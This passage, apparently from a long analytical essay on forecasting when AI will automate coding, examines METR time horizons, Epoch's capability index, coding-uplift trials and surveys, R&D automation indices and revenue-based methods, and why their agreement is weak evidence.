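Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty, and σ converts any number to a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. The researchers fitted all the values of C, D and α together to 1,324 scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared, because other models have scores on both of the benchmarks involved.

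The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so the researchers found, rather than assumed, that C rises steadily with time and with the logarithm of training compute. The reasoning becomes circular again only in the step from training compute to effective compute.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capability, explains that Epoch AI rescales the result for publication so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and that the index covers coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. Frontier models improved by 0.55 units a year on the original scale, or roughly 13 to 16 points on the published scale.

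The AI Futures Model treats ECI as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute. The line is set so that present effective compute corresponds to the present index value, 161 in August 2026, and its present growth corresponds to 15 points a year. Each OOM therefore adds 15 points if effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year, and 10 points if it grows by 1.5. A milestone at 206 points is three years away either way, because an error in the growth estimate cancels with the resulting error in points per OOM, as it did with the Llama slopes.

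That convention is sensible, but it limits what forecasters can learn from a new model. Suppose the best model a year later scores 170 instead of 176. Under the convention, this means effective compute grew more slowly than expected, so the forecaster lowers the growth rate g. The milestone stays at 206 points because it doesn't depend on the new score.

Someone still has to choose which score corresponds to the milestone, and the index offers little guidance. Ho and colleagues admit that it is unclear what a capability of 3 on their scale would mean. They suggest, among other things, measuring capability in familiar jumps. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, is half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4. But few people have a firm view of how many such jumps it would take to replace a company's programmers. Capability also has more than one dimension. Epoch AI found a second pattern in the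 scores, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which it named "Claudiness". Since the Automated Coder (AC) is a coding milestone, a company whose models have that profile might reach it at a lower index value than a rival.

The other suggestion is to translate the index into hours of human work. Ho and colleagues found that the index explains 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Time horizons are in a unit people understand, which is the main reason forecasters have used them to set a threshold.

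### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, contains 228 software tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier, each with a program that checks the result. METR times software engineers on each task, usually over about four attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For the 29 percent of tasks without usable timings, it relied on an expert's estimate. AI systems attempt the same tasks many times on their own.

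The original analysis fits a curve to each AI system's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the system's ability, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50 percent horizon is the task length where log₂(t) = α / β. At p = 0.8 the left side is 1.39, so the 80 percent horizon is 1.39 / β doublings shorter than the 50 percent one. If β is 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is about a fifth of the 50 percent horizon. GPT-4's 50 percent horizon was about 4 minutes.

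Kokotajlo pointed out in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that, under this method, a system can get better at some tasks and receive a shorter horizon. If it improves only on very short tasks, its curve can steepen and the 50 percent point can move to the left. He also understood that the people who timed the longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those who timed the shorter ones. He guessed that neither problem makes much difference in practice.

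Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the straight line relating task difficulty to log₂(t) with a flexible curve shared by all AI systems, which better predicted results on held-out tasks. On this curve, a 30-minute task in METR's suite is hardly harder for an AI than a 2-minute one, while difficulty rises at a steady rate outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

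When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each system's underlying ability instead of its horizon, and rescaled it to match, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. So the chart is still a good record of how fast ability has grown. But a forecaster who counts doublings up to some distant horizon also assumes that a doubling will keep representing the same gain in ability.

### From a horizon to a compute threshold

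To estimate R from METR's data, the AI Futures modellers plot task horizon against effective compute instead of date, then extend the curve to find the effective compute at which it reaches the 80 percent horizon they think an AC needs.

The effect of a tenfold increase in compute on task horizons can be measured to some extent. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two open families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Algorithms are roughly constant within each family, so the comparison avoids circular estimates of algorithmic progress. They estimated that horizons grow roughly as training compute to the power of 0.45, so ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8, or about 1.5 doublings.

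Suppose the best model has an 80 percent horizon of 3.1 hours and a working year has 2,000 hours. The table gives the distance to three possible requirements for an AC. The last column uses the rate of 1.5 doublings per OOM.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Months at 4 months a doubling | Months at 7 months a doubling | OOM of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 5.8 | 23 | 40 | 3.8 |
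| One year | 9.3 | 37 | 65 | 6.2 |
| 100 years | 16 | 64 | 112 | 10.6 |

The last column runs from nearly 4 OOM to more than 10, a gap about as wide as the one between short-timeline and long-timeline forecasters. Kokotajlo asked whether a one-month horizon was enough or whether an AC would need a 100-year horizon. If horizons keep doubling every four months, then after a year of new models every row will need three fewer doublings, but none will have become more credible than the others.

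The growth rate matters about as much here as the required horizon. Moving from a four-month to a seven-month doubling time adds 28 months to the one-year case, while raising the required horizon from one year to 100 years adds 27 months with a four-month doubling time. Each new measurement helps show whether the doubling time is nearer four months or seven, but forecasters have mostly based the required horizon on their impressions of what current models can do, as Kokotajlo did when he cut his figure from three years to one in April 2026.

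Confusing calendar hours with working hours can also distort a forecast. Ho and colleagues projected a time horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028. Their own formula gives about 1,900 hours for the capability they expected by then, which is roughly a working year, so they seem to have counted weeks of 168 hours. Treating a month as 730 hours instead of 167 adds 2.1 doublings to the requirement, or more than eight months at the faster pace.

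Estimates of horizon growth per OOM of effective compute also need to account for AI's help with research. Until August 2026, the AI Futures modellers matched recent horizon growth to how fast effective compute would have grown if only humans had done the research. Suppose horizons double three times a year, and effective compute grows by 1.2 OOM a year but would have grown by 1 OOM without AI's help. The old calibration gives 3 doublings per OOM, which puts a required horizon of one year 3.1 OOM away, or 2.6 years at the actual growth rate. The correct figure is 2.5 doublings per OOM, so the requirement is 3.7 OOM, or 3.1 years, away. The modellers fixed this because they estimated that AI had begun to speed up research by more than a negligible amount.

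### Whether each doubling gets easier

It is also unknown whether the curve bends upwards beyond the data, towards the infinite horizon that the AI Futures modellers expect. With Kokotajlo's settings in December 2025, switching to a plain exponential moved the forecast for the AC from 2029 to 2034. With a four-month doubling time, the exponential version gave 2030.

The forecast is even more sensitive to other settings. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa noted that changing the one parameter that controls this bend could move the forecast date for the AC from 2028 to 2049. He suspected that time horizon is "too poorly defined" to determine its value. His own model uses 8 parameters instead of 33 and replaces horizons with a direct link between effective compute and the share of AI research that AI can automate. He lists that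 link as one of his two main uncertainties, so the uncertainty remains in a different part of the model.

The curve could also bend the other way. The next table starts from the same 3.1 hours and a first doubling of four months, and shows the results if each later doubling takes 10 percent more or less time than the one before.

| Required 80% horizon | Months if doublings slow by 10% each | Months at a constant pace | Months if doublings speed up by 10% each |
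|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 29 | 23 | 18 |
| One year | 57 | 37 | 25 |
| 100 years | 143 | 64 | 33 |

A 100-year task horizon arrives 15 months after a one-month horizon if horizon doublings speed up, but more than nine years after if they slow down.

Nguyen and Fithian's work clarifies the dispute. If ability grows steadily, horizons grow faster than exponentially when longer tasks stop getting much harder for AI, so that a one-year task is barely harder than a one-month task. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that this can happen over part of the range. But Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason for the straight line to continue beyond the present range, and they think the curve could be unusually flat or unusually steep there. A steep stretch would make the AC's threshold higher than the straight line implies. The theoretical argument for an infinite horizon doesn't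 rule out a steep stretch, because it only concerns where the curve ends up.

METR originally estimated that task horizons double every seven months, and the AI Futures modellers now use four to four and a half. This speed-up could reflect an upward bend in the trend or a temporary push. In 2024 companies began to spend far more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's new figures, forecast a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of compute and companies can no longer expand it so quickly. In December 2025 Kokotajlo also leaned towards a temporary push, partly because other benchmarks had sped up too, and nobody expects those to bend upwards. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), newly tested models were still on the fast trend by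 April 2026.

Ho and colleagues' data support his point about other benchmarks. They found that frontier capability grew 0.35 units a year until around April 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterwards. But their test for such breaks also detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on simulated data that had none. Even if the test detected every real acceleration, a detection would have a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.38, or 2.6, which would raise even odds to 72 percent. It would also be evidence only that progress sped up, and wouldn't show whether horizons are bending upwards, whether companies found a productive use for extra compute, or whether AI has begun to speed up research.

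The seven-month and four-month doubling times also imply different growth in effective compute. If each OOM adds 1.5 doublings, a four-month doubling time requires effective compute to grow by 2 OOM a year. Fivefold compute growth and Ho and colleagues' sixfold algorithmic gain would give only 1.5 OOM. Either algorithms have improved faster than sixfold a year, or each OOM now adds more doublings than it did in Llama and Qwen. Both explanations fit METR's chart equally well, but the first raises g and leaves the threshold distant, while the second brings the threshold closer.

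### What a compute slowdown would show

That ambiguity will last as long as inputs keep growing at the same pace. Compute and task horizons have both risen steadily since 2019, so it is hard to tell how one depends on the other. If compute growth slowed, forecasters could see whether horizon growth slowed too.

Whitfill and colleagues worked out what one might do. They assume that horizon depends on effective training compute, and that algorithmic progress depends on the compute that companies spend on experiments. Once algorithmic progress has settled into a steady rate, and if training and experimental compute grow together, the growth of horizons is proportional to the growth of total research compute:

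horizon growth = a × (1 + b) × compute growth

Here a is the 0.45 from the Llama and Qwen comparison. The second factor, b, is how much faster algorithms improve when experimental compute grows faster, and the cited estimate for OpenAI is about 0.95. The product is 0.89, so doubling research compute almost doubles the horizon, and halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of horizons. If the model also includes a role for human researchers, the growth rate of horizons falls by about 45 percent instead.

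This version of the threshold uses research FLOP, which, unlike effective compute, can be counted without a capability score. With the starting point above, a one-month requirement is about 2 OOM of ordinary research compute away, a one-year requirement 3.2 OOM and a 100-year requirement 5.4 OOM. Forecasters can compare these figures directly with companies' building plans.

The model predicts large delays under OpenAI's own projection of its computing budget to 2030, which grows at the usual pace until about 2028 and then slows. A 50 percent horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80 percent horizon of one month arrives seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. The delays are larger for longer horizons and higher reliability because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown.

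The evidence for this straight line is reasonable but thin. A single slope for both families explained 91 percent of the variation in log horizon, after allowing for each family's and benchmark's starting level. Horizons levelled off somewhat for the biggest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text. Correcting for that raised the share of variation explained to 95 percent. The fixed amount of text may also explain why Ho and colleagues got such a low return to compute from Llama 3.1, a result they found suspicious and couldn't account for. Most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and METR's direct tests of the Llama models were less careful than usual. If the levelling-off is real, a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two.

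The speed-up since 2024 is a bigger problem for the model, in which the doubling time can fall from seven months to four only if research compute grows 1.75 times as fast. Frontier training compute has grown fairly steadily since 2020, at fivefold a year, and Whitfill and colleagues describe OpenAI's research compute as close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart. So something else contributed to the recent pace, and that factor might continue or fade when compute growth slows.

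A slowdown in the growth of physical compute would help show which of three accounts of the present trend is right. Suppose horizons now double every four months, and the growth of physical compute falls from 0.7 orders of magnitude a year to 0.4. The three accounts then give different predictions.

| Account of the present trend | Distance to a one-year horizon | Doubling time after the slowdown |
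|---|---|---|
| Each OOM buys 1.5 doublings, and algorithms keep their pace | 6.2 OOM | 4.7 months |
| Each OOM buys 3 doublings, and algorithms keep their pace | 3.1 OOM | 5.7 months |
| Algorithms slow in proportion to compute | depends on the slope | 7 months |

If algorithms keep their pace, a forecaster who accepts a one-year requirement could learn from the slowdown whether the threshold is 3 or 6 OOM away, which steady growth would never reveal. But doubling times of 4.7 and 5.7 months differ by almost half a doubling after a year, so measurement error would blur the difference, and algorithms might slow by some intermediate amount. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that progress depends on compute and not on labour, which rules out AI speeding up its own development through software alone. If horizons kept growing at the old pace through a deep slowdown, that would be the first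 assumption to drop, and the forecaster would have learned something about how much research AI was already doing.

### The limit of METR's measurements

All of these tests require measurements of long horizons, and METR is close to the limit of what it can measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones. Nguyen and Fithian put the longest human time in the current suite at 30 hours and think going beyond that would be difficult. METR's chart stops with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in May 2026.

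Timing longer tasks takes a lot of labor because people have to complete them. If four engineers attempt each task, 30 one-month tasks take about 20,000 hours, or ten working years. Thirty one-year tasks would take 120 working years, and people might need more than a year to finish them, by which time the models they were meant to test would be out of date. METR could use expert estimates instead of timings, as it already does for some tasks, but those are guesses about jobs nobody has done under controlled conditions.

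The ceiling removes the evidence when it would become most useful. If the 80 percent horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will be 25 hours after one year and about 200 after two. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, it will be 32 hours after one year and about 1,300 after two. Uncertainty in the estimates could easily hide the difference at one year, but the difference at two years would be clear with suitable tasks. On a suite that stops at 30 hours, models would pass nearly everything after two years in both cases, and METR could report only a lower limit. The likelihood ratio between the two accounts would be close to 1. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have basically given up on measuring horizons by 2027, leaving nobody able to tell whether they were still growing exponentially or heading towards infinity.

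Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project now also bases the AC's threshold on coding uplift and AI companies' revenue, giving uplift the most weight. ECI can remain usable too, as long as people write harder benchmarks, though the newest benchmarks look harder than they are until some model does well on them. But ECI can't replace the missing horizons, because Ho and colleagues fitted their conversion to models with horizons of a few hours at most. A forecaster who uses that conversion to turn a future score into months of work is assuming a straight line over the range in dispute.

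## How far AI already speeds up or automates research work

Measurements of AI's effect on real work are easier to relate to the Automated Coder (AC) than time horizons are, because the AC is defined by an effect on work. The AI Futures Project says a company has an AC when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. If AI already makes those engineers twice as productive, a forecaster only has to estimate how much larger that productivity gain must become to meet the definition.

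That number is coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a company's programmers. The AI Futures Project preferred it to time horizons in the August 2026 update because its modellers are less uncertain about what uplift an AC implies, and because they expect uplift to follow a steadier curve as effective compute grows. They concede that uplift is harder to measure than time horizons, which turns out to be a serious drawback.

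### Extrapolating uplift to the Automated Coder

The simplest version of the method has three inputs. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the modellers track uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at a fixed interval:

months to the AC = d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

U is the present uplift, U* is the uplift at which a company would have an AC, and d is the doubling time of U − 1 in months. Kokotajlo's medians are 2x for U, 20x for U* and 5 months for d. U − 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one input at a time.

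| Input changed | Doublings needed | Months to the AC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 |
| The AC requires 32x | 5.0 | 25 |
| Present uplift is 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 |
| Present uplift is 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 |
| Present uplift is 4x | 2.7 | 13 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 |

The 32x figure is the median in the full AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo uses 20x in the simple version because the full model leaves out the possibility of a company handing tasks to AI even where AI does them less efficiently than people. Using 32x instead of 20x changes the date by only four months. By comparison, raising the required time horizon from one month of work to 100 years added 41 months at a four-month doubling time. Most of the uncertainty now comes from the present level of uplift and its growth rate, both of which people can in principle measure.

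Twenty-one months corresponds to 1.8 orders of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute if inputs grow by 1 OOM a year, and about 2.7 OOM if they grow by 1.5 OOM a year. Even the 1.04x row gives only 3.7 OOM at the slower rate. These estimates span a narrower range than the horizon method's, which ran from nearly 4 OOM to more than 10, partly because they assume steady doubling.

There is a reasonable case for that assumption. Suppose AI does a share f of the coding work instantly and engineers do the rest at their usual speed. Uplift is then 1 / (1 − f), and uplift minus 1 is f / (1 − f), which is the odds that AI does a given piece of work. An uplift of 2x means AI does half the work, 20x means 95 percent and 32x about 97 percent. If f climbs an S-shaped logistic curve towards 100 percent, those odds grow exponentially. The full model sets the top of the curve above 100 percent, because a curve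 that only approached 100 would always leave some important tasks to people. Uplift therefore grows nearly exponentially until the AC gets close, then faster.

The method can also distinguish between forecasters who agree about inputs. Suppose they all accept an uplift of 2x today and 20x at the AC, with inputs growing by 1 OOM a year. If the AC is 3 OOM away, uplift minus 1 has to double about every 8.5 months, reaching an uplift of 3.7x a year from now. If the AC is 10 OOM away, the doubling time is 28 months and uplift will be 2.3x in a year. Chip prices and training budgets would look the same in both cases. A yearly measurement of uplift accurate to within about 0.3 would be strong evidence about which forecaster was right.

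A reader of the August update objected that speeding up engineers is not evidence that AI can replace them. However large the speed-up, the reader argued, it produces nothing if there are no engineers to speed up, so evidence of AI working without human coders should count for much more. This is a good objection. If AI does 95 percent of the work and can't do the last 5 percent at all, engineers are 20 times as productive, but a company that fired them couldn't finish any product.

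The full model handles this by assuming a distribution of task difficulty, which determines whether the last tasks are automated soon after the others or form a long tail. The distribution resembles Davidson's effective FLOP gap, applied only to coding. If the tail took 2 OOM more than steady doubling implies, the AC would arrive two years later at 1 OOM a year, about as long as the largest delay in the table. The required uplift is therefore less of a guess than the required horizon, but the modellers have not measured the tail.

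### What METR's trials measured

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up work today would come from experiments that randomly allow or forbid its use. METR has run two such experiments, in which developers listed the tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, METR randomly assigned each task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed", and the developers recorded how long each task took.

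The first trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers. They took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), an uplift of 0.84x.

The second trial, which METR (2026) described in February, began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by 18 percent for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, with an interval from 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer. It cut task time by 4 percent for the 47 new recruits, with an interval from 15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer. Both intervals include no effect. The two estimates correspond to uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x, the range that Kokotajlo cites, and he treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound.

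METR considers the second result unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI, as the trial required for half their work. Some refused to join for this reason. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. Others ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, and couldn't say how long a task had taken.

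The missing tasks are the ones where AI helps most, so the true uplift was probably higher than the trial found. How much higher depends on how much work the developers held back. Suppose they submitted tasks that would take 75 hours without AI, which AI speeds up 1.2x, and held back tasks that would take 25 hours, which it speeds up 5x. With AI, all the tasks would take 67.5 hours instead of 100, an uplift of about 1.5x. That is well above 1.2x but far below 4x. The example leaves out developers who didn't join the trial, who METR thinks include the most active users of AI.

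METR is a more credible source because it has no coding tool to sell and published a result that it thinks is too low. But its subjects were open-source developers using public tools, while the AC is a milestone for a leading AI company, whose staff may have better models months before anyone else. A trial inside such a company would be much more relevant. Among other changes to its design, METR suggests running shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and assigning each developer to work with or without AI for the whole study. Assigning developers this way would make it even harder to recruit people who like AI.

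### What people report about their own productivity

Surveys are cheaper than trials, and companies can run them on their own staff, but people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by about 40 percentage points.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The two can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. For example, a researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand, even though the project hardly needs one. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast. Three questions about value had medians between 1.4x and 2x, although METR had worded two of the questions so that the answers should roughly agree.

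METR doubts even these lower figures. About 2 percent of the people it emailed replied, and it found many of the other respondents through its own contacts. It looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. In the two cases where it could see the finished work, it was confident that the respondents had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial and corrected, or overcorrected, for it.

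The survey also asked about other years, which allows a rough estimate of the doubling time. The median uplift was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and an expected 2.5x for March 2027. Measured as uplift minus 1, the growth from 1.3x to 2x is 1.7 doublings, or one every 7 months. The growth from 2x to 2.5x is 0.6 of a doubling, or one every 20 months, though people may be bad at forecasting exponential growth. With the other two inputs at Kokotajlo's medians, the AC is 29 months away at the first pace and more than seven years away at the second, so the same respondents' answers support both a short timeline and a fairly long one.

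Kokotajlo's rate comes from surveys at Anthropic. Staff reported a median uplift of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and a geometric mean of 4x with Claude Mythos Preview about seven months later. The uplift above 1x therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months. Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term capability trend, so the modellers dated it to when the trend would have produced such a model, which lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, who both thought growth was slower.

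The comparison is unreliable because one figure is a median and the other a geometric mean, and because the earlier group consisted of 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The later figure seems to come from a March 2026 poll of 130 people from across the research teams, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). If heavy users gain more than their colleagues, a like-for-like comparison would show even faster growth.

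Kokotajlo accepts that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this wouldn't distort the doubling time unless the overestimate had grown significantly. METR's distinction between speed and value gives a reason to think it has. As AI improves, people use it for more work they wouldn't otherwise have done, which widens the gap between how fast they feel and how much they achieve. Anthropic tried to prevent this by polling staff about projects they would have worked on anyway, but it still expected the true figure to be somewhat below 4x.

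An error in the later survey affects the forecast twice, because it changes the estimates of both current uplift and its growth rate. With a starting uplift of 1.25x and the interval lengthened to 12.5 months, as the correction for Mythos Preview implies, a later figure of 4x means that uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months and the AC is 9 months away. If staff overstated their uplift and it was really 2x, the doubling time is a little over 6 months and the AC is 27 months away. No plausible change to the required uplift moves the date that far.

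METR (2026) also reviewed, in May 2026, a risk report that Anthropic had published in February. It concluded that the staff survey cited in the report gave little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. The surveys published with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) recommended changing the sample size, answer options and framing. METR also suggests asking managers, who may judge the gains more soberly than the people using the tools.

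Even in retrospect, it is hard to estimate how much AI speeds up research. The AI Futures Project has lowered its estimate of the speedup in software research in early 2025, when it published its *AI 2027* scenario. This is one reason the speedup looks further behind that scenario than other measures do.

### Evidence from code and work records

Some researchers avoid self-reports by estimating how long finished work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI used language models to make this estimate for every contribution that 41 core engineers made to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In the second quarter of 2026, the engineers completed work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI on 8 percent of their working days, up from 2 percent a year earlier. In a similar study of seven of its own technical staff, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Code had cut the time for assisted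 tasks by factors from 1.5 to 13.

Both organisations treat their numbers as upper limits. Without AI, engineers would build less or build something simpler, so the hours credited to AI include many that nobody would have spent. The METR study also counted only tasks that people had chosen to do with AI, which is the opposite of the trial's selection problem. Together, the two METR studies put uplift above 1.04x and below 13x, a range far too wide to show whether the threshold is 3 or 10 OOM away.

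Anthropic reports larger numbers for its own work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase, and in the second quarter a typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. The 80 percent figure can't be used as f in the formula above, where it would imply an uplift of 5x, because it is a share of lines of code and not of work. People still decide what to build, write instructions and check the result.

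In September 2026 Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, which seems closer to a direct measure of how much research AI automates. It rates the company's research and development tasks on a scale designed by Epoch AI, from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3 AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it does most of the task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic based the ratings on internal records, including Slack messages. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90 percent was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no area of work at AL5.

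This steep rise should not be extrapolated the way uplift is. The odds of a task being at AL4 rose from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3 in six months, which is at least five doublings. At that pace, 95 percent of the work would be at AL4 by around March 2027. But many tasks were probably already close to the boundary between AL3 and AL4, and modest model improvements moved them across it together. The index also doesn't measure how much time people save, because supervising a task could take a tenth of the original effort or more than half.

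For the AC, the share of coding at AL5 would matter more, because a company could keep doing that work after laying off its engineers. So far that share is zero. Forecasters who place the AC 3 OOM away and those who place it 10 OOM away would both have expected this in August 2026, perhaps with slightly different confidence. Forecasters will learn more from the index once some kinds of work reach AL5, because they can then measure how long the rest takes to follow, which the uplift method has to assume.

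The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks lasting a few days. According to Help Net Security, people had stepped in during more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours, so a count of successes would overstate what the agents could do without engineers.

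Both companies sell the models they are rating, so they gain from high numbers. Anthropic's motives are more mixed. Its index came out days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*), and a fast rise supports his argument. Anthropic itself cautions that no standard method exists and that AI systems may be judging AI-made work (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*). It plans to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and they could check the ratings. Until they do, the change in the index over time is probably more reliable than its level, as long as Anthropic keeps the method fixed.

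### Faster coding and faster research

Anthropic's most cautious estimate covers its research as a whole. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, in its August risk report, the company said AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. A low figure is reassuring in a risk report, so the company may have an incentive to understate the speedup here.

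This is compatible with much faster coding. If half of a research project consists of coding and AI makes that half 4 times as fast, the whole project takes 62.5 percent of the original time, a speed-up of 1.6x. Even if coding took no time, the speed-up would be only 2x. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already reached this kind of limit, because its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

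Coding uplift may hit a limit of this kind. If reviewing takes 10 percent of the original effort and AI can't shorten it, uplift can't exceed 10x and will never reach the extrapolated 20x. Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures modellers, similarly suspects that the AC may depend on whether companies can trust AI's judgement and intentions, as well as on its technical skill. Such problems have presumably already reduced uplift, so the present trend reflects them. But if skill improves faster than trustworthiness, the trend could slow before the AC arrives.

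The slowdown might come in work whose results are hard to check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt describes giving AI agents two large software projects whose results were easy to check. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a difficult AI research task, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mainly because they were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue. The difference comes from feedback. Agents can keep correcting their own mistakes when they can write and run tests, but not when they need an expensive experiment to find out whether they were right.

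Little of the current research at AI companies is easy to check in this way, so Greenblatt expects strong performance on easily checked tasks to bring a moderate speed-up until something else limits progress. A forecaster who sees uplift rise from 2x to 4x should ask which tasks produced the gain. If it came from tasks with cheap tests, the remaining tasks may need several more OOM, and the rise would be weaker evidence about the threshold than the formula implies. Greenblatt doesn't think large gains require good judgement, though. As he understands it, much progress comes from fairly uninspired research, so very fast engineers with mediocre ideas could still speed it up considerably.

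The difference between coding and research also matters for the growth rate g, because the AC's threshold depends on coding uplift, while effective compute grows faster only if AI speeds up research as a whole. A company could therefore be close to an AC before AI had added much to g. The input data would then look ordinary until shortly before the milestone, so a forecaster who watched only inputs would get no early warning.

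### Revenue, and why three methods agree

The AI Futures Project's other new method fits a curve relating the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to ECI, then extends it to the revenue the modellers think a company would have when it first built an AC. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points of ECI, so at 15 points a year it would grow tenfold every year. The modellers expect a slowdown soon and use a median growth rate of 5 to 7 times a year.

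Revenue is easier to measure than uplift but less closely tied to the AC. The modellers point out that a company's income also depends on its profit margins and on how much of its computing power it uses to serve customers. A company might build an AC and keep it for internal use, or earn enormous sums from AI that still needed human programmers. If the guess for the required revenue is wrong by a factor of 10, the date moves by 14 to 17 months at the modellers' growth rates. Nobody has a strong reason to rule out an error that large for revenue, though it would be hard to defend for the required uplift.

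The modellers estimated an AC date separately from time horizons, uplift and revenue, then combined the three estimates in a weighted mixture. The three dates were similar. Kokotajlo said this struck him because he had only guessed the parameters and left the calculation to the model, and he took the agreement as some reason for more confidence.

The agreement between the three methods is a weak reason to trust the forecast. The same few people chose the parameters for every method, and they already had their own forecasts. They admit that they may have been "subconsciously biased" towards confirming their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters. With the other inputs at Kokotajlo's medians, a present uplift of 1.2x puts the AC 33 months away and one of 4x puts it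 13 months away, and both uplift figures have some evidence behind them. Three methods with that much freedom could easily agree because the modellers shared a hunch, so their agreement is probably about as likely under a shared hunch as under a sound forecast.

All three methods also use the same projection of effective compute, and Halstead noted that nobody had updated the data behind it since December 2025. If those figures are too low or too high, all three dates are wrong in the same direction and could still agree. Halstead thought the model was too confident, and he lowered its 70 percent chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60 percent.

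## What individual model releases changed in published forecasts

Wiblin (2026), a podcast episode, describes two swings in public forecasts of advanced AI. Short timelines spread quickly in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. In the second half of that year, people moved their dates later than they had been before those models appeared. A few forecasters have published reasons for their dates. These concern the growth of inputs, the capability that each unit of compute provides, the capability that the milestone requires, and the workings of the forecasting model. New releases mostly changed estimates of capability per unit of compute. Forecasters revised the required capability less often, and when they did, they relied on an argument or on their impression of an AI model.

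### Cotra's revision of 2022

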